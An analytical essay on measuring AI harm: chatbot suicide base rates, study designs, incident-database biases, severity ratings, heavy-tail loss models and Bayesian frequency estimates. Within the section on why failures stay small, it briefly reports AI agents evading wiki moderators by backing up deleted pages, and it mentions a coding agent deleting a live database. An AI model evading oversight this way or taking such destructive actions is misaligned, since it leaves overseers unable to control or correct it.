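In September 2026, OpenAI put the number of people who use ChatGPT each week at 1.2 billion. In *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), from the International Association for Suicide Prevention, gives the age-adjusted rate as 8.9 per 100,000 people. With the rate rounded to 9, the expected number of suicides among ChatGPT's users is:

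1.2 billion × 9/100,000 = 108,000 a year

This is about 300 deaths a day that would occur among users even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some of these people will have told it about their suicidal thoughts. If one in twenty had done so (an invented figure), 5,400 families a year could find such a conversation after a death to which the chatbot did not contribute. A striking case is therefore not necessarily evidence of an effect. A transcript in which the chatbot encourages suicide is much stronger evidence than one in which the user only mentions it, because it shows how the chatbot could have contributed. But the person might have died anyway.

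Suppose ChatGPT raises the suicide rate among its users by 1%, adding about 1,080 deaths a year. The relative risk would be 1.01, so the attributable fraction for any one death would be about 1%. If ChatGPT prevents no suicides and hastens none that would have happened anyway, about 99 in every 100 families of users who died by suicide would be wrong to blame it, and nobody could tell which family was right. No family could show from the statistics alone that ChatGPT was more likely than not a cause.

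An effect can therefore be large even when no single case can be proved. Each year, the extra deaths in this example would be more than twenty times the 50-death threshold for a large incident, but they would not count as one because they would not be a single event. Most of them would also be missing from the incident databases, which record particular cases.

The result changes if the harm is concentrated in a group that investigators can identify. Suppose all 1,080 extra deaths occurred in a group where 1,000 people would have died anyway. The RR in that group would be 2.08 and the attributable fraction 52%, just enough to meet the civil standard. The 1% figure applies only to someone if all we know about them is that they used ChatGPT. For a particular person, the right comparison is with people who had a similar history and used the chatbot in a similar way.

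The base rate is also uncertain. UN News (2025) gives regional rates from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa. These rates would give between 48,000 and 138,000 expected deaths. The WHO's 2021 estimates cover 183 member states, but it had to model the figures for 97 of them, which account for about 61% of suicides. It also warns that countries often under-report or misclassify suicide. Between 2019 and 2021 the world rate fell from 9.0 to 8.9, or about 1%. Ordinary changes in the rate could easily hide an effect of the size in this example.

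AI users are also not a representative sample of the population. For *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025 and found that 10.3% used AI at least daily.

| Share who were | Daily users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Aged 25 to 44 | 53.9% | 37.4% |
| Aged 65 or over | 7.2% | 21.6% |
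| In households earning $100,000 or more | 34.2% | 18.3% |
| Living in urban areas | 40.8% | 27.8% |

Some of these differences would raise the expected suicide rate and others would lower it. In most countries, for example, men die by suicide more often than women, while people with higher incomes tend to be at lower risk. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. In another American survey, *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 71% higher odds of using AI for mental health support. Simply comparing users with non-users could therefore give a result that is wrong by far more than 1%, in either direction.

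### What the studies have found

Researchers have looked for psychiatric harm in medical records, surveys and trials, but none of this work has yet produced a reliable estimate of the relative risk of suicide or psychosis.

A Danish team searched the records of 53,974 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots between September 2022 and June 2025, and found them in the notes of 126 patients. For 38 of these, the notes suggested that chatbot use might have made the illness worse, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Another 32 patients seemed to have used chatbots constructively, such as for company or to learn about their condition. The researchers wrote that their results were not evidence of causation, because nobody knew what would have happened without the chatbot. They also warned against using the 38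 cases to estimate how common such harm is, since staff had not routinely asked patients about chatbots.

The OECD monitor nevertheless recorded the study as an incident. The machine-written explanation in OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) states that chatbot use "has directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides. Anyone who counts that entry as an attributed harm relies on a causal claim that the Danish researchers explicitly declined to make.

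*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 patients who received mental health care, the search identified 28 (0.013%) with a psychotic disorder that chatbot use seemed to have worsened. For 17 of the 28 (61%), this was a first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients whose chatbot use looked neutral. People may be more vulnerable to chatbots early in their illness. Doctors may also ask new patients more about recent habits.

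Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared in the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The timing is suggestive because that model had a documented tendency to flatter and agree with users. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) also found that Reddit posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT began to rise in the same month as the release. But the number of weekly users grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). With that growth, most of the cases would have come after GPT-4o's release even if the risk per user had never changed. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation.

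Surveys reach more people, but it is hard to tell cause from effect in their results. Perlis and colleagues found at least moderate depression in 32.0% of daily AI users and 25.9% of everyone else. The raw RR is about 1.24, which would give an attributable fraction of 19% if the whole difference were causal. After adjustment for factors such as age and income, daily users had 29% higher odds of depression, a figure that overstates the increase in risk because depression was so common in the sample. The data are equally consistent with depression leading people to use AI more. By contrast, *Beyond Frequency* found no link between how often Chinese university students used AI and their symptoms of depression. Students who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms, and those who used it to look up information had slightly fewer.

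*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reviews a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. The figure is worrying, but it depends on how teenagers remembered and interpreted the conversations, and it doesn't show how many then came to harm. The same review describes a study that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, which is evidence that the link exists at least partly because illness leads to use.

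Trials deal with this problem by assigning people to groups at random. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but reduced emotional dependence. People who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial levels of both.

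The last of these results attracts the most concern, but it doesn't come from random assignment. Participants chose how long to talk, and people whose lives were getting worse may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been. Studies with such a group have found some benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness companion had better well-being than students not assigned the app. These studies are far too small and short to detect an effect on suicide.

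OpenAI has data on far more people. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what shares of weekly users show signs of distress. The last column applies those shares to the 2026 user count, assuming the shares have not changed.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users, October 2025 | Equivalent among 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 |
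| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million |

These figures show how many people in distress use ChatGPT, but not whether it made them better or worse. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method could alter the estimates a lot. Bergson and colleagues suggest that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figure for psychosis, but the comparison is weak. Their figure is the share of patients with a documented case over more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of users with possible signs in a single week.

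*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) found no research that had followed young chatbot users over time to measure the effect on suicide risk. Most of the studies it reviewed tested how chatbots reply to prompts that researchers had written. Such tests can reveal that a product is dangerous, but not how many people it has harmed.

### What study would settle it?

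The most convincing study would be a very large randomised trial. Researchers could not ethically assign people to a chatbot they believed to be dangerous, but a provider about to introduce a new safeguard could give it to a random half of its users first. With consent and strict privacy controls, independent researchers could then link accounts to health and death records and compare the two groups.

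The table shows roughly how many people a one-year trial would need in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year and, in line with the WHO's rough estimate, 20 suicide attempts for every death.

| True relative risk | People per group, counting deaths | People per group, counting attempts |
|---|---|---|
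| 2 | 260,000 | 13,000 |
| 1.1 | 18 million | 900,000 |
| 1.01 | 1.75 billion | 87 million |

A trial that counted suicide deaths could not detect a 1% effect even if it included every ChatGPT user. Counting suicide attempts would make the effect much easier to detect, although hospitals record attempts less reliably than deaths. Researchers could also concentrate on people at high risk, among whom both outcomes are more common. If the effect were much larger in some of them, the trial might identify a group in which individual cases could meet the civil standard of proof.

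Such a trial would compare the existing chatbot with a safer one. To compare the existing chatbot with no chatbot, researchers would have to recruit people before they began using one, measure their mental health, and follow both users and non-users for years. Bergson and colleagues call for prospective studies that include chat logs, which would help show whether a decline in someone's health came before or after heavy use. Some confounding would probably remain, so such a study could establish a doubling of risk much more convincingly than an increase of a few per cent. Either design would need the provider to supply complete usage records, and would work best in the 86 countries where the WHO considers death registration good enough to use directly.

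## Why are large incidents rare and hard to model?

Large incidents are rare in the record of AI harm. Some of this rarity is real, because several things usually have to go wrong together before an AI system can do so much damage. The rest comes from how people notice and record harm. With so few large incidents to study, analysts struggle to estimate how bad the next one could be.

### Why most failures stay small

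A failure usually has to get past several safeguards before it does great harm. At PocketOS, the agent got past most of them, but Railway's separate disaster backups prevented a permanent loss.

Suppose three safeguards stand between an AI system and a disaster, and each misses 1 in 100 harmful actions. If they fail independently, one harmful action in a million gets past all three. But if 1 in 1,000 harmful actions exploits a weakness that all three share, about 1 in 1,000 gets through, a thousand times as many. Engineers who test each safeguard alone would measure the same 1 in 100 miss rate in both cases.

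Independence is hard to achieve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write, defend and test, cites an experiment by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson. They found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard problems. The overlap is likely to be worse when the same AI model writes and checks the code.

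Most AI systems have also had limited reach. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that Waymo's self-driving cars covered very few miles in California for years after their first recorded incident there in 2016. Autonomous vehicle use grew roughly a hundredfold over the decade the paper studied. One car can injure only the people near it, so a large incident would probably need a fault that affected many cars at once. A chatbot with a billion users has far more reach, but any harm it does is mostly confined to individual conversations.

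People often interrupt a failure before it grows. Uber suspended all its self-driving operations after a fatal crash in 2018. During the NotPetya cyberattack, companies not yet infected heard about the growing number of victims and switched off their computers, as Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) recount in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*.

Interruption works best when the person who notices the problem can also stop the system. In the DSEWiki case, a moderator cleaned up the agents' posts on 2 June, according to the timeline in Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), but the activity increased sharply two weeks later. By 19 June, agents had noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". The activity collapsed only after OpenAI's staff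 found out. According to collusion.wiki, this took a day.

No one is in a position to stop the use of some AI tools. People had copied the main open-source deepfake programs thousands of times before any regulator took an interest. After adjusting for media attention and the availability of the tools, Abraham and colleagues estimated that the level of deepfake incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of their data.

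### What the record leaves out

Incident databases would mostly miss a small rise in suicides among chatbot users, along with other harms that have no single event to report. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates the severity of cases in the AI Incident Database, explicitly leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

Incident databases also depend heavily on the press. To test how much this matters, Abraham and colleagues compared the autonomous-vehicle cases in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025 with an unusually good official record, California's collision reports. The state requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on its public roads to report every collision within ten days.

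| | AI Incident Database | California's mandatory reports |
|---|---|---|
| Events per month | 0 to 4 | Up to 22 |
| Months with no events | More than half | None |

The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. Allowing for reporting delays raised it to no more than 0.20. The researchers also used each series to sort the months into phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion". The two sets of labels agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Some of the mismatch may be because the database also includes crashes outside California. But anyone who had only the database would have learned very little about when collisions were common.

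Journalists' preference for dramatic events makes recorded incidents look worse on average than incidents really are. Journalists ignore most minor failures but would almost certainly report a disaster in which an AI system obviously played a part. However, the database would omit a large loss if nobody noticed the AI system's role, which makes the record look too mild. An analyst can't tell from the database which of these errors is larger.

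Even recorded events may have wrong details, because a mistake can easily go uncorrected when there are few sources. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) built a dataset of AI incidents from news stories in several languages. In two public collections it used for training, most incidents had only a few reports, and even relatively large ones rarely had more than 40 or 50.

The OECD monitor's entry on DSEWiki, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection*, gives May 2023 as the start of the activity. Willison's timeline shows that it began in May 2026, and NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki. And A Hack That Went Undetected* says so explicitly. The OECD entry is labelled "AI generated" and warns that it does not represent the OECD's official views. An analyst sorting incidents by stated start date would put this one three years too early, in a period when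 far fewer people were using AI agents. One wrong date hardly changes a yearly total of several thousand, but it could seriously distort a study of a rare type of incident.

### What severity ratings can and cannot show

The MIT tracker is the main attempt to rate the severity of AI incidents on a large scale. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The tracker rates each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each type of harm, such as physical or financial. A rating of 1 includes incidents with no reported harm of that type.

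A language model produces these ratings. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original method, which sent two requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for each incident. In the first, the model summarised the news reports and listed the harms. In the second, it rated each harm using only that list, because commentary in the reports had led to errors. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating that differed from a human's by one or two points.

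The company Arcola AI now runs the process. The MIT AI Risk Initiative claims on one web page that the model's ratings match experts' ratings about as well as two experts' ratings match each other, and it promises an article on this. But another of its pages says that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study. Until the article appears, it is safest to treat the ratings as rough.

The ratings suggest that most recorded harms are small. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from the tracker. For direct financial harm, 1,166 (78%) were rated 1 and only 10 (0.7%) were rated 5. Human coders had earlier found a similar pattern on a different scale. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* tallies list 46 negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe harms, with 16 unclear.

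The MIT AI Risk Initiative also reports that the number of incidents rated moderate or high in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. Like the rise in the database's totals, the increase could reflect wider use of AI or closer press attention.

Giudici and colleagues measured how concentrated the harms were. Economists often measure the concentration of income with a Lorenz curve, which shows what share of the total goes to each part of the population, and reduce the curve to one number, the Gini index. Giudici and colleagues used a Lorenz zonoid, which extends this idea to several measurements at once, in this case the direct, indirect and inferred harm from each incident. Environmental harm had the highest concentration, 0.461 on one of their indices, followed by damage to infrastructure and property.

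The index measures how unevenly the number of incidents is spread across the five ratings. Environmental harm scores highest because nearly all of its incidents are in the bottom group, not because a few disasters caused most of the harm. By the paper's formula, a category in which every incident had the same rating would score 0.462, almost exactly the environmental figure. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that only one incident has ever been rated above negligible for direct environmental damage. On the paper's separate measure of severity, the environmental category ranks last for direct harm. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high concentration score does not by itself mean greater severity.

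The study's ratings are ordinal. They rank levels but don't measure the distance between them, so the study doesn't show whether a few events account for most of the loss, and an analyst cannot average the ratings as if they were dollars or deaths. For example, a rating of 1 could stand for a loss of $10,000, a 3 for $1 million and a 5 for $10 billion.

| Group | Ratings | Average rating | Average loss |
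|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 3 | 3 | $1 million |
| B | 1 and 5 | 3 | About $5 billion |

The two groups have the same average rating, but their average losses differ by a factor of 5,000. A single level can also cover a wide range of losses, as on a related scale that MIT FutureTech used in a survey of experts, where the top level for financial harm runs from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion. Ratings are also hard to compare across types of harm, since Mylius does not claim that a 4 for privacy is as bad as a 4 for physical harm.

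Analysts can still use the ratings to count the incidents that reach a given level. But they can't use them to estimate how fast the chance of a loss falls as its size grows, which determines the risk from very large events.

### Heavy tails and the Pareto distribution

The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, also called a power law. If L is the smallest loss the model covers, the chance that a loss exceeds some larger amount x is:

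Pr(loss > x) = (L/x)^α

A loss ten times larger is 100 times rarer if the tail index α is 2, but only about 13 times rarer if α is 1.1. When α is above 1, the average loss is L × α/(α − 1), and the worst fraction p of events accounts for a fraction p^(1 − 1/α) of the expected loss.

| Tail index (α) | How much rarer a tenfold larger loss is | Average loss, as a multiple of the smallest | Share of expected loss from the worst 1% of events |
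|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 times | 1.5 | 5% |
| 2 | 100 times | 2 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 13 times | 11 | 66% |

When α is 1.1, the worst 1% of events accounts for about two thirds of the expected loss. But a record of 100 events has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing none of these events. An analyst with such a record would, on average, estimate the mean loss at about 3.8 times the smallest loss, when the true figure is 11 times, and could not tell from the data that anything was missing.

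If α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite, because each tenfold range of loss sizes adds at least as much to the average as the range below it.

### Estimating a tail from a few events

Real losses rarely follow a Pareto distribution over their whole range. Statisticians therefore often use a method called peaks over threshold, which ignores small losses and models only those above a high threshold, u. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, shows that for many kinds of data these large losses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

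Pr(loss > y, given that it exceeds u) ≈ (1 + ξ(y − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale of the losses and ξ sets the weight of the tail. For a heavy tail, ξ is 1/α, so an α of 1.1 corresponds to a ξ of about 0.91. The overall chance of a loss above y is this result multiplied by the chance that a loss exceeds u.

If the threshold is too low, the data include ordinary losses that do not fit the formula, but if it is too high, very few events remain. Nobody has dollar losses for 1,000 AI incidents, but suppose an analyst did and kept the largest 5%. If the true α were 1.1, a typical 95% interval from those 50 events would run from about 0.7 to 2.6. At 0.7 the expected loss is infinite, while at 2.6 the worst 1% of events accounts for only about 6% of the expected loss. The analyst would need about 1,700 events above the threshold to rule out an infinite expected loss.

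The events should also be reasonably alike, and AI incidents often aren't. The AI Incident Database covers technologies as different as self-driving cars and chatbots. Mylius told TIME that this makes it very difficult to see patterns in the whole dataset. Car crashes and deepfake frauds probably have different tails, so a single curve fitted to both may not describe either.

The closest real data come from cyber insurance. Henderson and colleagues began with a published list of 24 cyber events over 30 years, each with economic losses of at least $800 million. Only six came from the last decade, too few to fit the tail of a loss distribution. They therefore used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for smaller events with more than one victim, and found over 150. They used the number of victims, weighted by the number of claims in each year, as a rough proxy for loss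 size.

The number of victims is a moderately good guide to an event's cost. All four of the period's billion-dollar events were among the ten with the most victims. But the MOVEit breach, which had the most victims, cost about $1 billion, while the CrowdStrike outage, which had the third most, cost $1.7 billion.

The victim counts fit a power law with a tail index of 0.74. (The paper gives the exponent for the density of events at each size, 1.74, which is always one higher.) From this, Henderson and colleagues estimated that an event 100 times the size of MOVEit would happen about once every 206 years. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 resampled versions of their data, and the standard deviation of the answers was 621 years, three times the estimate. They estimated that an event ten times the size of MOVEit would happen once every 28 years. They counted nine such events in the previous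 28 years, although most of the losses came before 2005.

Analysts can also borrow a distribution from an older technology. In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), Perrier considers a warehouse that replaces its existing equipment with an AI-driven robot. The analyst keeps the old equipment's known distribution for most cases and adds a small probability, ε, of an extreme failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts would have to choose ε and the weight of the tail by judgement until real data were available.

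That judgement can largely determine the result. In an invented case, ordinary failures cost $10,000 on average, and 1 in 1,000 failures is extreme, with a loss of at least $1 million. The average loss per failure is about $13,000 if the experts choose a tail index of 1.5, and about $31,000 if they choose 1.05. No existing AI data could show which choice was better.

### When many systems fail together

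All these estimates treat each incident as a separate event, but AI systems in different firms may fail for the same reason. Suppose 1,000 firms use AI and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. The firms might fail independently, share one model that fails in 1% of years, or be divided equally among three such models.

| Arrangement (all figures invented) | Average failures a year | Chance of a year with none | Failures in a 1-in-100 bad year |
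|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 10 | Almost zero | About 18 |
| Three models that fail independently | 10 | 97% | About 333 |
| One shared model | 10 | 99% | 1,000 |

The average is the same in every row. If the risks are independent, one year of records gives a fair idea of the danger. If the firms all share a single model, the loss each year is either 0 or 1,000, and there is a 90% chance that ten years of records would contain no failures and make the firms look perfectly safe.

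The real market is probably closer to the lower rows. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that British financial regulators have identified this dependence as a possible risk to the whole financial system. A bank that checks its own use of a model still can't see how many other banks depend on the same one.

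Using more suppliers would help less than the middle row suggests if their models tend to make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose identical wrong answers more often than they would by chance. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in financial markets, found that the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weak models from the same company. If this holds more widely, which the paper leaves open, systems could fail in more similar ways as they improve. Even then, much more would have to go wrong for a shared wrong answer to lead to a shared disaster.

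Automated systems have failed together before. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, trading programs that followed similar rules briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off the value of the market. Prices recovered quickly, so the final loss was far smaller than the loss at the worst moment, which makes the size of such an event hard to define.

### A risk that keeps changing

Even if analysts wait for more data, older incidents may be a poor guide to current systems. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks that agents can complete without human help doubles about every four months. At that rate it would grow about 500-fold in three years, so a three-year record would combine systems that could do very different amounts of damage. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, so he has a commercial interest in arguing that conventional insurance methods will not work, but this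 does not affect the arithmetic.

The mix of incidents in the record has also changed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of reported incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation grew each year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness shrank. A tail distribution fitted to incidents from 2021 might therefore not describe those from 2025.

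A change in how much a system is used can easily look like a change in how dangerous it is. Abraham and colleagues found that the number of autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024. The number per million miles fell, but the fall was not statistically significant, so it does not establish that the cars became safer. For most other AI systems, nobody outside the provider has a measure of use as good as miles driven.

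Growing use also makes the worst incident worse, even if the systems don't change. With a Pareto distribution, the largest loss among n events typically grows in proportion to n^(1/α). If α is 1.1, ten times as many events produce a largest loss about eight times as big. Trout and colleagues argue that the upper limit of severity is rising, and compare invented refund policies in 2022 with wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025. More dangerous systems could explain that change, but so could much greater use of similar systems. Their separate argument, that agents' capabilities are growing faster than their reliability, is a better reason to think that the tail itself is getting heavier.

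### Could crossing a threshold produce a heavy tail?

If the data cannot settle the shape of the tail, theory might help. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) presents a mathematical model of an AI system that becomes catastrophic by crossing a threshold. A single number, c, describes the pressure on the system, which might be its computing power or the strength of the attacks on it. The system stays in a safe state while c is below a critical value, c*, but jumps to a different state and causes a loss when c rises above it.

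Perrier's central claim is that, for very large losses, the chance of a loss above y equals the chance that c exceeds the threshold by a small margin:

Pr(loss > y) = Pr(c ≥ c* + η(y))

The margin η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. On this view, anyone who can limit the chance of crossing the threshold has also limited the chance of a catastrophe. The result rests on several assumptions:

- one measurable number controls the danger;
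- the loss is zero, or small, below the threshold;
- a bigger jump always means a bigger loss;
- c varies randomly and has a real chance of crossing c*;
- the jump becomes infinitely large as c approaches c* from above.

The last assumption is a problem because, as y grows, the right-hand side of the equation approaches the chance of crossing the threshold, which is above zero. Taken literally, the equation implies that every crossing causes an unlimited loss. Perrier's main example, a type of jump called a fold, also doesn't satisfy the assumption. In a fold, the size of the new state grows with the square root of the distance beyond the threshold, so a system that barely crosses it does little harm, and a huge loss requires c to go far past c*. The losses then have a Pareto tail only if c itself has one, so the threshold doesn't explain the heavy tail.

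A modified version can produce a heavy tail. If the loss is inversely proportional to the distance beyond c*, the chance of a loss above y is roughly proportional to 1/y, a Pareto tail with α = 1. But then the systems that barely cross the threshold do the most harm, which is hard to believe of real AI systems.

Perrier presents this as a toy model, uses no data, and acknowledges that people still disagree about what the controlling number would be. Perrier reasonably advises engineers who find a measurement that predicts sudden dangerous changes to keep it well away from the critical value. But the model gives little reason to expect AI losses to follow a power law.

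### The case against a pure power law

A pure power law also allows losses of any size, but an incident cannot kill more people than are alive or destroy more wealth than exists. Losses may stop growing long before those limits because people respond. Henderson and colleagues point to the NotPetya shutdowns and to evidence that the loss per record falls as data breaches get larger.

In their main test, the victim counts were consistent with a power law (a p-value of 0.52, where a value below 0.1 would have counted against it). Two alternatives fitted slightly better on average, but the differences were far too small to choose between the three. One alternative was a power law with a cutoff, in which the largest events become much rarer than a pure power law predicts. The other was a lognormal distribution, whose tail also eventually falls faster. They continued with the pure power law because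 they wanted a worst case.

Whether the limit matters depends on the tail index. The next table gives the average loss under a Pareto distribution when no loss can exceed a cap. The $1 million minimum loss is hypothetical.

| Tail index (α) | Cap of $1 billion | Cap of $1 trillion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $2 million |
| 1.1 | $6.0 million | $8.5 million | $11 million |
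| 0.74 | $20 million | $137 million | Infinite |

When α is 2, the cap makes almost no difference to expected loss. It matters more when α is 1.1, and a cap of $1 billion also reduces the share of expected loss due to the worst 1% of events from 66% to 37%. When α is 0.74, the index from the cyber data, the cap largely determines expected loss. Two analysts who agreed about every past event could then produce estimates of expected loss that differ by a factor of seven, because one thought the worst possible loss was $1 billion and the other thought it was $1 trillion.

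A pure power law can be a useful approximation of how often losses occur within the range already observed. It is a poor basis for an expected loss when α is close to 1 or below, because most of the result then comes from events that nobody has seen, including some that could not happen. Analysts should use a capped distribution and show the result for several caps. For AI incidents, they would have to choose both the cap and the tail index mostly by judgement.

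## How does one incident change the estimated frequency?

Frequency takes less guesswork to estimate than severity, because analysts only have to count incidents and measure exposure. Even a count of zero puts an upper limit on the rate. If incidents occur independently at a constant average rate, the chance of seeing none in n units of exposure is e^(−rate × n), which is 5% when the rate is about 3/n. After n units without an incident, an analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, a result called the rule of three.

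After ten years without an incident, the upper limit on the frequency is 0.3 a year, or about one incident every three years, so a system with that record could still be fairly dangerous. Lowering the limit to one incident in a hundred years would take 300 years without an incident.

### Updating on a first incident

The rule of three gives a limit, not a best estimate, and it no longer applies once an incident occurs. The Gamma-Poisson model handles both cases. It assumes that incidents follow a Poisson distribution, so at a rate λ the chance of k incidents in exposure T is (λT)^k × e^(−λT)/k!. The analyst doesn't know λ, and describes the prior with a gamma distribution. Its density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ), and its mean is a/b. Multiplying the two, as Bayes' rule requires, gives another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + T in place of b. The new estimate is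 its mean:

posterior mean = (a + k)/(b + T)

The prior works like an earlier record of *a* incidents in *b* units of exposure. For a given mean, larger values of *a* and *b* represent more confidence in the prior, so it takes more data to move the estimate away from it.

After exposure T, the estimated frequency is a/(b + T) with no incidents and (a + 1)/(b + T) with one. The first incident therefore multiplies the estimate by (a + 1)/a.

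| Value of a | What the prior is worth | Effect of the first incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost no earlier knowledge | 3 times higher |
| 2 | Two earlier incidents | 1.5 times higher |
| 20 | Twenty earlier incidents | 1.05 times higher |

Statisticians often use a = 0.5 and b = 0 when they know very little beforehand. With those values and ten years of data, the estimated rate is 0.5/10 = 0.05 a year after no incident and 1.5/10 = 0.15 after one. The second figure is very rough, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.47. It would take another twenty years without an incident for the estimate to fall back to 0.05.

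Two analysts can therefore see the same incident and disagree about whether it triples the estimated risk or hardly changes it. They should choose a and b before the incident, since anyone who chooses them afterwards can get almost any answer.

### When the attribution is doubtful

On 26 July 2026, a Waymo self-driving car and another vehicle collided in Los Angeles. MyNewsLA blamed Waymo in its headline, *Waymo Critically Injures Driver in Crash* (2026), while police were still investigating. An analyst counting crashes caused by Waymo could not yet justify either including or excluding this one.

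The model can use a fraction instead. If q is the probability, after all the evidence, that an event is attributable to the system, the estimate becomes:

posterior mean = (a + q)/(b + T)

With a = 0.5, b = 0, ten years of data and q = 0.6, this gives 1.1/10 = 0.11 a year. This estimate is the average of the two earlier ones, weighted by their probabilities: 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

The probability q must cover both identification and causal attribution. If an analyst is 80% sure that a particular company's agent took an action and 75% sure that, if it did, the action caused the harm, q is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. These judgments must also account for the base rate, but using the higher frequency estimated after the event to raise q for that same event would count the same evidence twice.

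Rounding q to one or zero, as a civil court in effect does, can distort a count badly. If ten deaths each have a 40% chance of being attributable, the expected number is four, but an analyst who applied the civil standard to each would count none.

The analyst adds up the probabilities of several doubtful events. The total gives the right average but may not show how uncertain the count is. Suppose there are ten such events in ten years, each with a q of 0.1. Together they add one to the count, so the estimate is 0.15 a year. If the cases are unrelated, the true number is probably close to one. But if they all depend on the same disputed question, such as whether a certain chatbot design can cause a psychotic episode, the true number may be zero or ten. There is then a 90% chance that the estimate should be 0.05 a year and a 10% chance that it should be 1.05. Many of the lawsuits against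 chatbot companies may be linked in this way.

### Choosing the category after the event

After the PocketOS deletion, an analyst could ask how often coding agents delete a live database, how often AI agents destroy any kind of data, or how often any software does. If the analyst picks a category because an incident has just happened in it, the count can't be zero, so the estimate will be too high.

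Suppose there are 20 types of large incident, and each occurs once in 200 years on average (invented figures). The chance that at least one occurs in any decade is 63%. If one does, and the analyst looks only at that type, the model with a = 0.5 and b = 0 gives a rate of 0.15 a year, which is 30 times the true rate of 0.005. An analyst who had listed all 20 types in advance would get 0.15 a year for the whole list, where the true total is 0.1. If there is no other reason to distinguish between the types, dividing that estimate equally gives 0.0075 a year for each.

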